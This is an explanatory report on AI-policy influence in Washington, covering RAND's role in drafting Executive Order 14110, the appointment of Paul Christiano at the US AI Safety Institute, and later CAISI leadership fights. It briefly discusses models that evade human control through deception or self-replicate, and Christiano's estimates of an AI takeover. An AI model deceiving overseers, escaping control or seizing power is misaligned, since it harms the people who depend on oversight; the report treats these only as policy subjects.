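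Companies also pay for congressional staff to visit them. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026) uses House and Senate travel disclosures to trace trips by the Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit founded in December 2024. Senior aides visited companies such as Meta, Amazon and Palantir in American cities and stayed at a five-star hotel on a trip to London. Of the group's 15 advisers, 12 were current or recent corporate lobbyists, at least six of them for AI companies or their investors. A Democratic fundraising firm that works for senators including Schumer set up the group.

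A company has much less chance to influence a draft through a tour, which lasts days, than through a fellowship, which lasts a year. But the hosts of a tour choose what the visitors see and whom they meet, while a fellow works under the senator's staff. Tours are also better documented publicly, since both chambers publish disclosures of them, whereas the House required no reports on fellows when the Project On Government Oversight examined the rules in 2018.

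In May 2026 a dozen aides spent three days in Austin as guests of the ITI Institute, an arm of a technology trade association. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that they met executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The group included senior counsels from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, and the legislative directors of two Democrats who co-chair their party's AI task force. Four days after the trip, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft bill that would bar states from passing new AI rules for three years. The trade association had long wanted such a ban and praised the draft.

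The trip is unlikely to have produced the draft, because 269 pages could hardly have been written in four days and none of the aides Shaw identified worked for Obernolte or Trahan. The draft would also require outside safety audits of large developers twice a year, although the association had lobbied for voluntary standards. The trip could have more influence on later versions of the bill, since the subcommittee's counsels will work on it after hearing the companies' case in person.

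## The White House: RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI

None of the reports on congressional fellows identified a line of legislation written by a donor-funded adviser. Brendan Bordelon of Politico came much closer on 15 December 2023, when he reported in *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order* that researchers at the RAND Corporation had helped the White House write Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed on 30 October. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress, so a few officials and the people they consult can settle the text.

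### What RAND did and who paid it

Bordelon had a recording of an October RAND staff meeting, held a few days before Biden signed the order, in which RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told employees that RAND had helped draft it. According to Politico, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist, and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz, writing to RAND for the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), treated this description as an attempt to play down RAND's role. But the two descriptions are compatible, since RAND could have submitted its recommendations as drafts.

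This is better evidence than anything reporters found about the Horizon fellows, because the people who did the work admitted it. A chief executive talking to his own staff may exaggerate his organisation's importance, but RAND confirmed the main fact in public. Nobody has published the drafts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of RAND's wording the White House kept. Some retellings went further than the evidence. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) claimed that RAND's work included "drafting the final documents", which RAND has not confirmed.

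Matheny and Alstott had recently been colleagues of the officials they were helping, working on technology policy at the science office and the National Security Council in Biden's White House. Before that, Alstott had managed research programmes on AI and biosecurity at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. Matheny had run that agency and served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, by his own account (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). White House officials who wanted a text on dangerous AI models would probably have called them regardless of who was funding RAND.

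Open Philanthropy granted RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. The money was discretionary, so RAND's leaders had much freedom to choose the projects. Horizon had also placed two AI fellows at RAND, and Matheny sat on its board. He was also one of the five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic later said that he had left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz still described him as a member nine months after that date.

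At the October meeting, one employee worried that the link with Open Philanthropy could damage RAND's reputation for rigour and objectivity, according to CryptoRank's *RAND’s role in shaping Biden’s AI policy*. The worry deserves some weight because it came from an insider who had little to gain by raising it. RAND earns several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from government contracts, so it did not depend on Open Philanthropy the way CSET did. But a grant that is small for RAND as a whole could still pay for most of its work on AI policy, the subject in dispute.

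RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that RAND researches important topics and shares its findings with policymakers. That is true of any think tank and does not address the funder. A better reply is that RAND's own rules require it to screen projects for conflicts of interest and disclose who pays for its published research. But neither congressional testimony nor a draft for the White House is published research. Alstott's written statement to the Senate in September 2023 carried a note that it was not a research publication, and it did not name Open Philanthropy.

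### What section 4 required

Most of the order assigned tasks to federal agencies, but Section 4.2, the part that critics linked to RAND, also put duties on private companies. For these duties, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines this as a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

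Each company had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the finished model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who copies them can run), and how they were protected
- the results of its own tests for dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons, finding flaws in software, and self-replication

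Officials couldn't know in advance what a model would be able to do, so they used the amount of computing that went into training it to decide which companies had to report. The order applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ simple calculations. If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation every second, they would need about 400 million years to finish that many. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the limit was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

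The order also covered computing clusters, the large groups of linked chips on which companies train models. Anyone with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and power. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ limit in about eleven and a half days and the biological limit in about 17 minutes. In practice, reaching the 10²⁶ limit would take several weeks.

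Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since a well-designed model can outperform one that used far more of it. But a company knows the figure in advance, and an official can check it. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) cites estimates that the order's threshold was higher than the computing power used for any existing model, with OpenAI's GPT-4 just below it. By those estimates, the rule covered no model on sale in October 2023, but rather the models that the largest companies were planning.

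### Alstott's recommendations beside the order

Six weeks before Biden signed the order, Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations, which are the best public guide to what RAND wanted. Cruz's letter claimed that the order "captures all six". The table compares the proposals in Alstott's *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023) with the order's text.

| Alstott, 19 September 2023 | Executive Order 14110, 30 October 2023 | How close |
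|---|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips) must report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations on them | Owners report clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second; Commerce proposes rules for cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models | Partly |
| Developers must protect models from theft, perhaps from 10²⁶ operations upwards | Developers above 10²⁶ operations report how they protect their models | Same number, weaker duty |
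| Independent assessors check models before, during and after training, and unsafe models could be held back | Developers report their own test results; agencies write testing guidelines and build tools | Hardly |
| A safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety problems | No equivalent in section 4 | Not at all |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that make it, must check their customers | A framework encourages sellers to screen customers; federally funded researchers must buy from sellers that follow it | Partly |
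| Sellers must screen DNA above a set length (for example, 50 base pairs) for dangerous sequences | The same framework covers dangerous sequences but sets no length | Partly |

Cruz's claim is too strong. Five of the six subjects appear in the order, but in nearly every case Biden asked for less than Alstott. The largest difference is in the third row. Alstott compared his proposed checks to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, which can stop a launch. The order required a company to tell the government if it found its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but gave the government no new power to block the model's release.

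The limit for clusters was also looser. Nvidia's leading chip in 2023 could do roughly one or two thousand trillion operations a second, depending on the precision of the calculations, so a cluster would have needed between 50,000 and 100,000 of them to reach 10²⁰, compared with 10,000 in Alstott's example.

The law may explain much of this gap. The Defense Production Act lets a president demand information, but a licensing system would almost certainly have needed a vote in Congress. Officials kept roughly the part of the proposals that a president could order alone. The gap therefore does not show that the White House considered RAND's stronger ideas and rejected them on the merits.

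The closest match is the figure of 10²⁶, which Alstott offered as a possible threshold and which became the order's default. Copying is more likely than coincidence because Alstott's colleagues were sending the White House drafts of this section, though two groups could choose the same power of ten by chance.

### Where else the ideas came from

An AI researcher who spoke to Politico distinguished between technical assistance, which helps officials write up their own priorities, and being the "initial recommender" of a provision. On this view, RAND had become an "influence operation". Liberty Nation, a conservative website, repeated the remark in an article that also called RAND a "tech company". The distinction is useful, but applying it requires knowing what officials had in mind before RAND sent them anything.

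In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their most capable models before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, and protect unreleased weights from theft. The dangers they agreed to test for included biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model's ability to control physical systems, and self-replication. The executive order's interim list of tests is very similar. Section 4.2 thus required developers to report on much of what the largest of them had already promised to do.

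The 10²⁶ figure predates Alstott's testimony. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and many colleagues that Harris and Jaikaran cite, had suggested 10²⁶ operations as a possible threshold. This weakens the case that RAND invented the rule, but it does less to weaken the wider charge about a network. Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy also funded, and his co-authors included Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London and researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft. The number seems to have come from a small field in which the safety groups and the companies already worked together.

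The rule for cloud companies extended an earlier order, Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, to make American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers. Biden added a requirement to report large AI training runs. Screening of synthetic DNA also predates the 2023 order, which told officials to build on existing government guidance. The health department first issued voluntary guidance for sellers in 2010.

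RAND's likely contribution was to put existing proposals into a form officials could use, with definitions and numbers, when they needed a text. This is real influence, because an official with a few weeks to write a hundred pages will often accept a workable threshold from someone she trusts, and the threshold determines which companies the rule covers. There is no sign that RAND had to persuade a reluctant White House to worry about AI catastrophe, which would have been a larger achievement.

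### Present harms in the order

Critics feared that RAND's links with effective altruism would push aside harms such as racial bias and copyright infringement, but the order dealt with both. It told the attorney general to report on AI in sentencing, bail, policing and prisons, and the housing department to explain how software that screens tenants can break anti-discrimination law. The order also called for a plan for states' use of algorithms in public benefits, including ways to appeal to a human. The head of the Patent and Trademark Office was to recommend action on copyright after the Copyright Office finished its study. Other tasks covered workplace surveillance, errors by medical AI and the personal data that agencies buy from brokers.

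*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 150 requirements in the order. Only 23 of them, or 15 percent, concerned safety standards and testing, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Even those 23 were not all about catastrophic risk, since they included a Treasury report on cybersecurity in banks. The largest single category was hiring AI specialists into government, with 21 requirements, and civil rights was also among the largest. Many of the other 127 requirements dealt with visas, research money or the government's own software rather than present harms.

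Section 10 of the order directed the budget office to draw on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the critics, had helped write. The Blueprint was to inform minimum safeguards for government AI that affects people's rights, such as testing for discrimination and letting people appeal to a human. Venkatasubramanian's proposals thus shaped section 10 in much the same way as Alstott's may have shaped section 4.

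Counting the order's requirements makes it look somewhat stronger than it was, because they differed in force. The demands on AI developers in section 4.2 were binding, while much of the text on bias asked agencies to issue guidance or "encouraged" independent regulators to consider acting. According to Stanford HAI, 90 percent of the requirements in section 4 had a fixed deadline, compared with 64 percent in the civil rights section and half in the sections on workers and privacy. The same researchers had earlier found that agencies complete tasks with deadlines at a considerably higher rate than tasks without them.

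This is the critics' best evidence, though it has an innocent explanation, since enforcing discrimination law has no natural end date. Both kinds of work went ahead. Axios' *AI executive order hits 6-month mark* (2024) reported that when a set of deadlines arrived in April 2024, agencies had produced guidelines on dangerous biological materials, and the housing department had affirmed that bans on discrimination apply to AI.

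### The House letter and the order's repeal

The order gave much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was also setting up the US AISI. In December 2023 leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans for outside partners. They complained that NIST had not explained how it would choose which groups to fund, and that AI safety research too often relied on the field's own findings without criticism from outside experts. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) connected the letter to RAND and its ties to effective altruism.

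Before the committee became wary of RAND, Matheny testified at one of its hearings on AI in June 2023 (House Science Committee, 2023). RAND's expertise had not changed when the committee sent its letter six months later, but NIST was about to hand out public money and authority, and the members had learned more about who else was funding the potential recipients. Their request for an open selection process was reasonable whoever the candidates were.

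The Commerce Department began collecting information from companies under the reporting rule in early 2024 and proposed a permanent version that September, but had not completed it when Trump returned to office. On 20 January 2025 he revoked the whole order, including its civil rights provisions, along with dozens of Biden's other orders, in a document titled *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The repeal is poor evidence that the charge against RAND had persuaded anyone, because Republicans had many other objections to the order, including the belief that it would let officials censor speech.

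Fortune (2026) reported in May that Trump's advisers, who had attacked Biden's safety efforts as burdensome, were close to adopting many of the same policies. In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes some of its tasks as similar to those in Biden's order. Trump's order created a category of "covered frontier models" for voluntary early government oversight but stopped short of licensing. In August leading AI companies agreed to a framework that lets the government review such models.

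Officials who despised effective altruism thus ended up wanting information about the most powerful models before their public release. This shows that a government can reach the idea without the network's encouragement. It doesn't prove that Biden's White House would have written section 4 without RAND, because AI systems had become far more capable since 2023.

The new framework is also harder to check for outside influence. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the administration does not plan to publish it, so the public does not know which models it covers or what thresholds it uses. Biden's thresholds appeared in the Federal Register, where anyone could compare them with Alstott's testimony.

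### The documents on Ben Buchanan

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) renewed the charge against the Biden White House with new evidence from records the newspaper had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny worked at the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he hired Ben Buchanan from CSET, the centre Matheny had founded, to help with AI policy. Buchanan came on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's money, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in the same year that Matheny and Buchanan entered government.

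The records show that Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it at the end of every month. This weakens the charge, because taxpayers paid for his work at the White House, unlike that of the Horizon fellows in Congress. His link to Open Philanthropy's money was through his previous job and the man who hired him.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied" with legal and ethics rules and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said that Congress had passed the Act to bring academics into government and that Trump had used it to hire AI experts too. This is a good defence of the arrangement's legality, but it doesn't address whether officials who recruit former colleagues end up with too narrow a range of advice, which is a fair question about Matheny's choice. Still, officials in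 governments of every kind hire former colleagues, and Buchanan had led CSET's research on AI and cybersecurity, which was relevant to the job.

On policy, the Examiner concentrated on export controls on advanced chips. Semafor had called Buchanan a key architect of those controls. In a 2025 letter, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them, and it had an obvious interest in doing so because they hold back Chinese competitors. But Biden had introduced the main controls on China more than two years earlier, in October 2022, when Anthropic was a small start-up with no product on the market. Security officials had their own reasons to keep such chips from the Chinese military. The article conceded that donors often back people who already agree with them, though its headline did not include this caution.

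### The case against the five questions

There is little dispute left that the ties exist. Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND, Matheny's seats on the boards of Horizon and Anthropic's trust, and RAND's role in drafting the order are all documented or admitted.

The evidence that money shaped anyone's beliefs is much weaker. On 8 March 2023, at about the time of the grants or a little earlier, Matheny (2023) warned a Senate committee that AI could help to design advanced biological weapons. He and Alstott had also worked on such risks in government. More plausibly, Open Philanthropy's grants let people who already held these views spend more time and hire more staff to work on them, which may be why RAND had people free to write drafts in the autumn of 2023.

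This is the strongest case of influence on policy among those that reporters examined in Washington and London. RAND, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, wrote material for a presidential order at the White House's request or with its consent, and one number and several ideas in the final text match what its researcher had recommended in public. This does not prove that Biden would otherwise have ignored these risks, and the companies' commitments in July suggest that he would not have. Nor has anyone shown that Open Philanthropy asked RAND for any particular provision. Comparing RAND's drafts with earlier White House versions would show how much RAND added, but neither side has produced that evidence.

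Open Philanthropy wanted governments to take catastrophic risks seriously, and section 4 of the order did that. The case for a financial benefit is weaker than it was for licensing, because the order required companies to report but not to get permission. The duty to report fell on the companies building the largest models, including the one in which Moskovitz held shares. A start-up whose models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train had nothing to file. One that passed the limit would face some paperwork, a much smaller obstacle than a licence, which did little to protect Anthropic or OpenAI from competitors.

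Who wrote section 4 has no bearing on whether the risks are real. Alstott told the Senate that existing models could already help people without a state's resources to plan and carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. Researchers can test that claim by comparing what people can do with and without a model's help.

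## The US AI Safety Institute: the appointment of Paul Christiano

In early 2024 the US government had only begun to hire the specialists needed to test what people can do with a model's help. The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside NIST in November 2023 to do the testing that Biden's executive order had assigned to the department. In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign because the institute was about to give a senior post to Paul Christiano, who had advised both Open Philanthropy and Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce.

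### The report of a staff revolt

VentureBeat based its report of the threats on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". One of them also claimed that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process and that nobody had known about it until that day. The order had reportedly come straight from Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, although the post was not political.

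VentureBeat did not say where its sources worked, and readers argued about it. Sceptics thought the reporter would have described them as NIST employees if they had been, because that would have strengthened the story. Others replied that a reporter might leave this out to protect them from managers looking for the leak. Both guesses are reasonable. The article also did not say how many people were involved, so the threats could have come from two scientists or a whole laboratory.

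A week after the original report, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* called the staff's opposition a "mutiny". In April, Ars Technica, in a report that Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes at length, still called the opposition "rumors" and named nobody who had left. No resignation over Christiano has become public since. That doesn't mean the sources made it up, because people often threaten to resign and then stay. But the claim of a "revolt" rests on what two unnamed people said about an unknown number of others.

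### What Christiano had done and what he had predicted

Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. He pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people choose the better of two answers from a model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. He left to found the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on aligning future AI systems with human interests. The centre also started ARC Evals, the testing group that later worked with the British taskforce. Few people had more experience of the institute's main task, testing whether new models could do something dangerous.

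The controversy was mostly about what Christiano said on the Bankless podcast in 2023. He estimated "something like a 10-20 percent chance of AI takeover" that ends with humans dead. He put the overall risk higher: "maybe you're getting more up to a 50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI systems reach human level. He thought AI systems would most likely turn against people after being put to work everywhere, rather than attack out of the blue.

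Christiano's 50 percent is therefore the chance of doom once human-level AI exists. The chance of doom by a certain date is that figure multiplied by the chance that such AI has arrived by then. Someone who accepted his figure and saw a 60 percent chance of human-level AI within twenty years would put the chance of doom over roughly that period at 30 percent. "Doom" also has to cover more than the takeover he had just described, for which he gave a figure less than half as large. He hedged the 50 percent twice in a single sentence.

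Press reports left out most of this. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported that he predicted a 50 percent chance that AI development "would end in doom for humanity". The Daily Beast went further, reporting that he saw a "50/50" chance of AI "wiping out humanity", an outcome to which he had given a lower probability, though the same article reproduced a social media post that kept his condition about human-level AI.

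The correct figures are still alarming, because a 10 percent chance of a takeover that kills people is far more risk than most governments would accept from any other technology. A critic who thinks such estimates have no basis can object to 10 percent as easily as to 50.

### Process, belief and membership

The coverage conflated three complaints about Christiano: that the government had hired him too fast, that his beliefs were unscientific, and that he belonged to a movement. A person could agree with any one of them and reject the others.

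The complaint about haste is about procedure and would apply even to a candidate with no opinion on AI doom. Companies and other agencies use NIST's standards because they trust how it develops them. If a cabinet secretary picks a senior scientist herself and her own experts hear about it at the last moment, they can't compare him with other candidates. The House Science Committee had written to NIST in December 2023, so a closed appointment three months later looked like part of a pattern. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, replied on social media that a quick hire "should be celebrated not frowned upon", since the executive order set deadlines that required it. This is a good answer on speed but a weaker one on secrecy, because a manager with a tight deadline can still tell the staff who is coming. However, only one of the anonymous sources made the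 claim of secrecy.

The complaint about Christiano's beliefs starts from NIST's work, which is to make measurements that other laboratories can repeat. Nobody can repeat his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI takeover, because it is a personal judgment about an event that has never happened. Someone who holds that judgment might also choose tests that look harder for danger than for reassurance. Kaushik, who defended the appointment, took this complaint seriously. He told VentureBeat that the institute was in "uncharted territory" in trying to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models", and that he understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive. He hoped that Raimondo would reconsider if the appointment drove out NIST's best scientists.

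His main reply was that the executive order had given NIST and the institute specific tasks, including work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". That description is accurate for testing models but too generous for weapons. Christiano trained as a computer scientist, and testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent also requires a chemist. Still, the reply meets the objection, because the job did not involve estimating the odds of doom. A sceptic can check the result of a nerve agent test, whatever the person who designed it believes. Christiano's beliefs could still affect which tests the institute ran first, but so could those of an official who was sure there was no danger.

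Some people who shared Christiano's worries thought NIST was a poor place for research in which nobody yet agreed on what to measure, because the agency writes standards for settled science. Others pointed out that measurement is harder and more inventive than it sounds, and that NIST's physicists were very good at it.

The remaining objection concerns his association with effective altruism and longtermism, which, according to VentureBeat, staff feared could compromise the institute's "objectivity and integrity". At its weakest, this objection is guilt by association. The Daily Beast wrote that there were "many ways to tell" when someone subscribed to the movement's ideas, and applied this to Edouard Harris, a co-author of a State Department-funded report on AI risk, who had denied belonging to the movement. Such a test is not much use if denying the charge can count against a person.

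A stronger version of the charge would concern Christiano's personal ties. In 2017 he had shared a house with Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, who by 2024 was running Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had funded the Alignment Research Center. He had also been one of the trustees who help oversee Anthropic, and gave up that seat when he took the government job. The institute was going to test models from Anthropic and from OpenAI, his former employer, and even an honest official can find it awkward to publish bad news about a friend's product. Federal conflict-of-interest rules are stricter about shares and spouses than about old friends, so critics could reasonably have asked for a written promise that he would stay out of decisions about Anthropic, but they mostly talked about his philosophy.

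### The institute's first leadership

Raimondo went ahead with the appointment in mid-April 2024. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Christiano as head of AI safety, to design and run tests of frontier models for abilities "of national security concern". Contrary to the Ars Technica headline, he did not run the institute. Elizabeth Kelly had been its director since February, when Raimondo also made Elham Tabassi chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

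The other four people appointed in April had different backgrounds. Rob Reich was on leave from Stanford, where he worked on human-centred AI. Mark Latonero had helped draft the executive order at the White House. Adam Russell was an expert on forecasting and on how people work with AI, and Mara Quintero Campbell had managed Commerce Department projects on Covid and semiconductors. Christiano was the only one of the institute's seven leaders whom the coverage linked to effective altruism, but he held the post closest to the testing.

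The institute had little money. On the day of VentureBeat's report, Chuck Schumer announced up to $10 million to set it up, about a tenth of what the British taskforce had received. It had no power to regulate, so it could test a company's model only if the company agreed. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, and the institute then joined its British counterpart in evaluating Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first joint evaluation by the two governments. Nothing in this record suggests that Christiano used the post to promote his estimates of doom, but a single joint evaluation is too little to show whether his views affected which dangers the institute looked for.

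### Cuts and a new name

Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025 but did not close the institute. Kelly announced her departure in early February, and two weeks later reports emerged that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, explained that the institute was especially vulnerable because the cuts targeted people on probation, usually in their first year, and it was so new that this included most of its staff. Elon Musk led the wider programme of cuts, and his companies xAI and Tesla had not signed up to work with the institute. But the rule applied across the government, so it is weak evidence of a grudge against one office, and none of the reasons Meyer gave involved effective altruism.

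Meyer thought that the institute was "effectively done for". It survived, and on 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". He did not mention doomers. The Verge described the new mission as dealing with national security risks and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

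The Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name but kept much of the work Raimondo had given Christiano. According to CyberScoop, the centre had begun working informally with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies early in Trump's term, testing their models for the ability to hack and to help with biological or nuclear weapons. In London, ministers had similarly removed bias from the British institute's remit but kept its work on weapons risks. The Trump administration had no sympathy for effective altruism, but it continued to test for dangers that NIST's critics had called speculative, treating them as a matter of national security.

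### Collin Burns and the struggle over who runs the centre

The closest parallel to the Christiano affair came in April 2026, when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as the centre's director and dropped him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes an official who thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post account that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

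The Post's version fits the timing. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. There was also a sound reason to be careful, because the centre tests Anthropic's models and Burns, who had worked at the company since December 2024, may well have owned shares. Britain had dealt with a similar problem by having Ian Hogarth sell his holdings. But the conflict was obvious from Burns's CV, and a department that cared about it would have raised it before offering him the job.

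In both cases the objection was to the man's background. For Christiano, this meant his ties to effective altruism and his belief about risk, and for Burns it meant an employer that had quarrelled with the president. Mitchell's report does not mention effective altruism or Burns's opinions on catastrophe. Anonymous complaints from below failed to stop Christiano's appointment, while an objection from the White House apparently ended Burns's in less than a week.

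His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then worked at MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor. Critics could not plausibly call him a doomer or an Anthropic ally, but he lasted only three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported his resignation on 20 July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites an official who said the appointment had been temporary from the start. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI.

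By then the centre's independence was in doubt for other reasons. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, about reports that somebody had ordered the centre to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that Lutnick had invited the same two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. Three senior officials from the centre were now to move to the White House and report to them.

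The centre changed its name again that autumn, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News on 8 November 2026, said that the centre still had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would alter or bury findings that embarrassed the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more money.

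## Republican officials repeat the charge: Ted Cruz and David Sacks

In July 2024 Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to federal agencies about outsiders who worked on AI for the Biden administration. In a footnote he named Paul Christiano as an official with ties to a dominant company, meaning OpenAI, Christiano's former employer. Cruz did not mention Open Philanthropy. Over the next two years Cruz, a White House adviser and the defence secretary all repeated parts of the charge journalists had made in 2023, but they accused the network of a different kind of damage.

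### Cruz's letters to four agencies

Cruz wrote to the Commerce and Transportation departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation. In the letter to the foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he began by pointing out that agencies had hired only 150 people for AI jobs, even though Biden's executive order had given them more than 100 tasks and the White House had declared all those due within 180 days complete. He suspected that staff on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act had done some of the work, and he asked for their names, duties and agreements. He also asked whether agencies had given the work to existing employees.

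Cruz's request was reasonable, since the Act covers these agencies and government auditors had complained that nobody kept complete records of the loans. But he had already drawn a conclusion. His only cited source for the "critics" whose concerns he called reasonable was Brendan Bordelon's October 2023 article in Politico. From the New York Post he took the claim that Dustin Moskovitz was paying "his fellows" at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments. He then wrote that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside. Moskovitz was a philanthropist with shares in one AI company, so Cruz was attributing one donor's funding to an industry. The title of the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, went further by attributing the funding to Big Tech.

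Big technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows at the time through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Bordelon had reported this in December 2023, but Cruz did not cite the article. Those fellows worked in the Senate, two of them for Republicans, while Cruz's inquiry covered only the executive branch.

Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024) suggested that the letters could lead to a long investigation if Republicans won in November. Republicans won the Senate and Cruz became the committee's chairman, but he does not appear to have published any findings.

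### The letter to RAND

On 13 September 2024, less than eight weeks before the presidential election, Cruz wrote to Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, about its part in drafting Biden's order. He made five requests, which the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) summarises. He asked RAND to:

- explain its role in drafting the order
- identify the staff who had worked on it, anyone it had since hired from the government, and anyone whom another organisation had paid while they worked at RAND
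- list its federal grants and contracts on AI or misinformation since January 2021
- list its meetings with federal employees between June and November 2023
- hand over all documents and research it had given the government since January 2021

The last two requests covered the evidence that outsiders most needed, including the drafts that RAND sent to the White House. But the fifth also covered nearly four years of work by RAND, whose main customer is the government, and Cruz gave it two weeks to respond. His party was in the minority, so he could not compel an answer. If RAND replied, neither side has published the reply.

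Cruz relied heavily on Politico. Seven of the eleven footnotes to his passage on RAND's role and its ties to AI companies cite it, and five of those refer to Bordelon's December article on the order. Most of what Cruz added was weaker. He overstated how closely the order followed a RAND researcher's Senate testimony. He also wrote that the order let officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model", but the reporting rule applied only to companies that had or were planning extremely large models.

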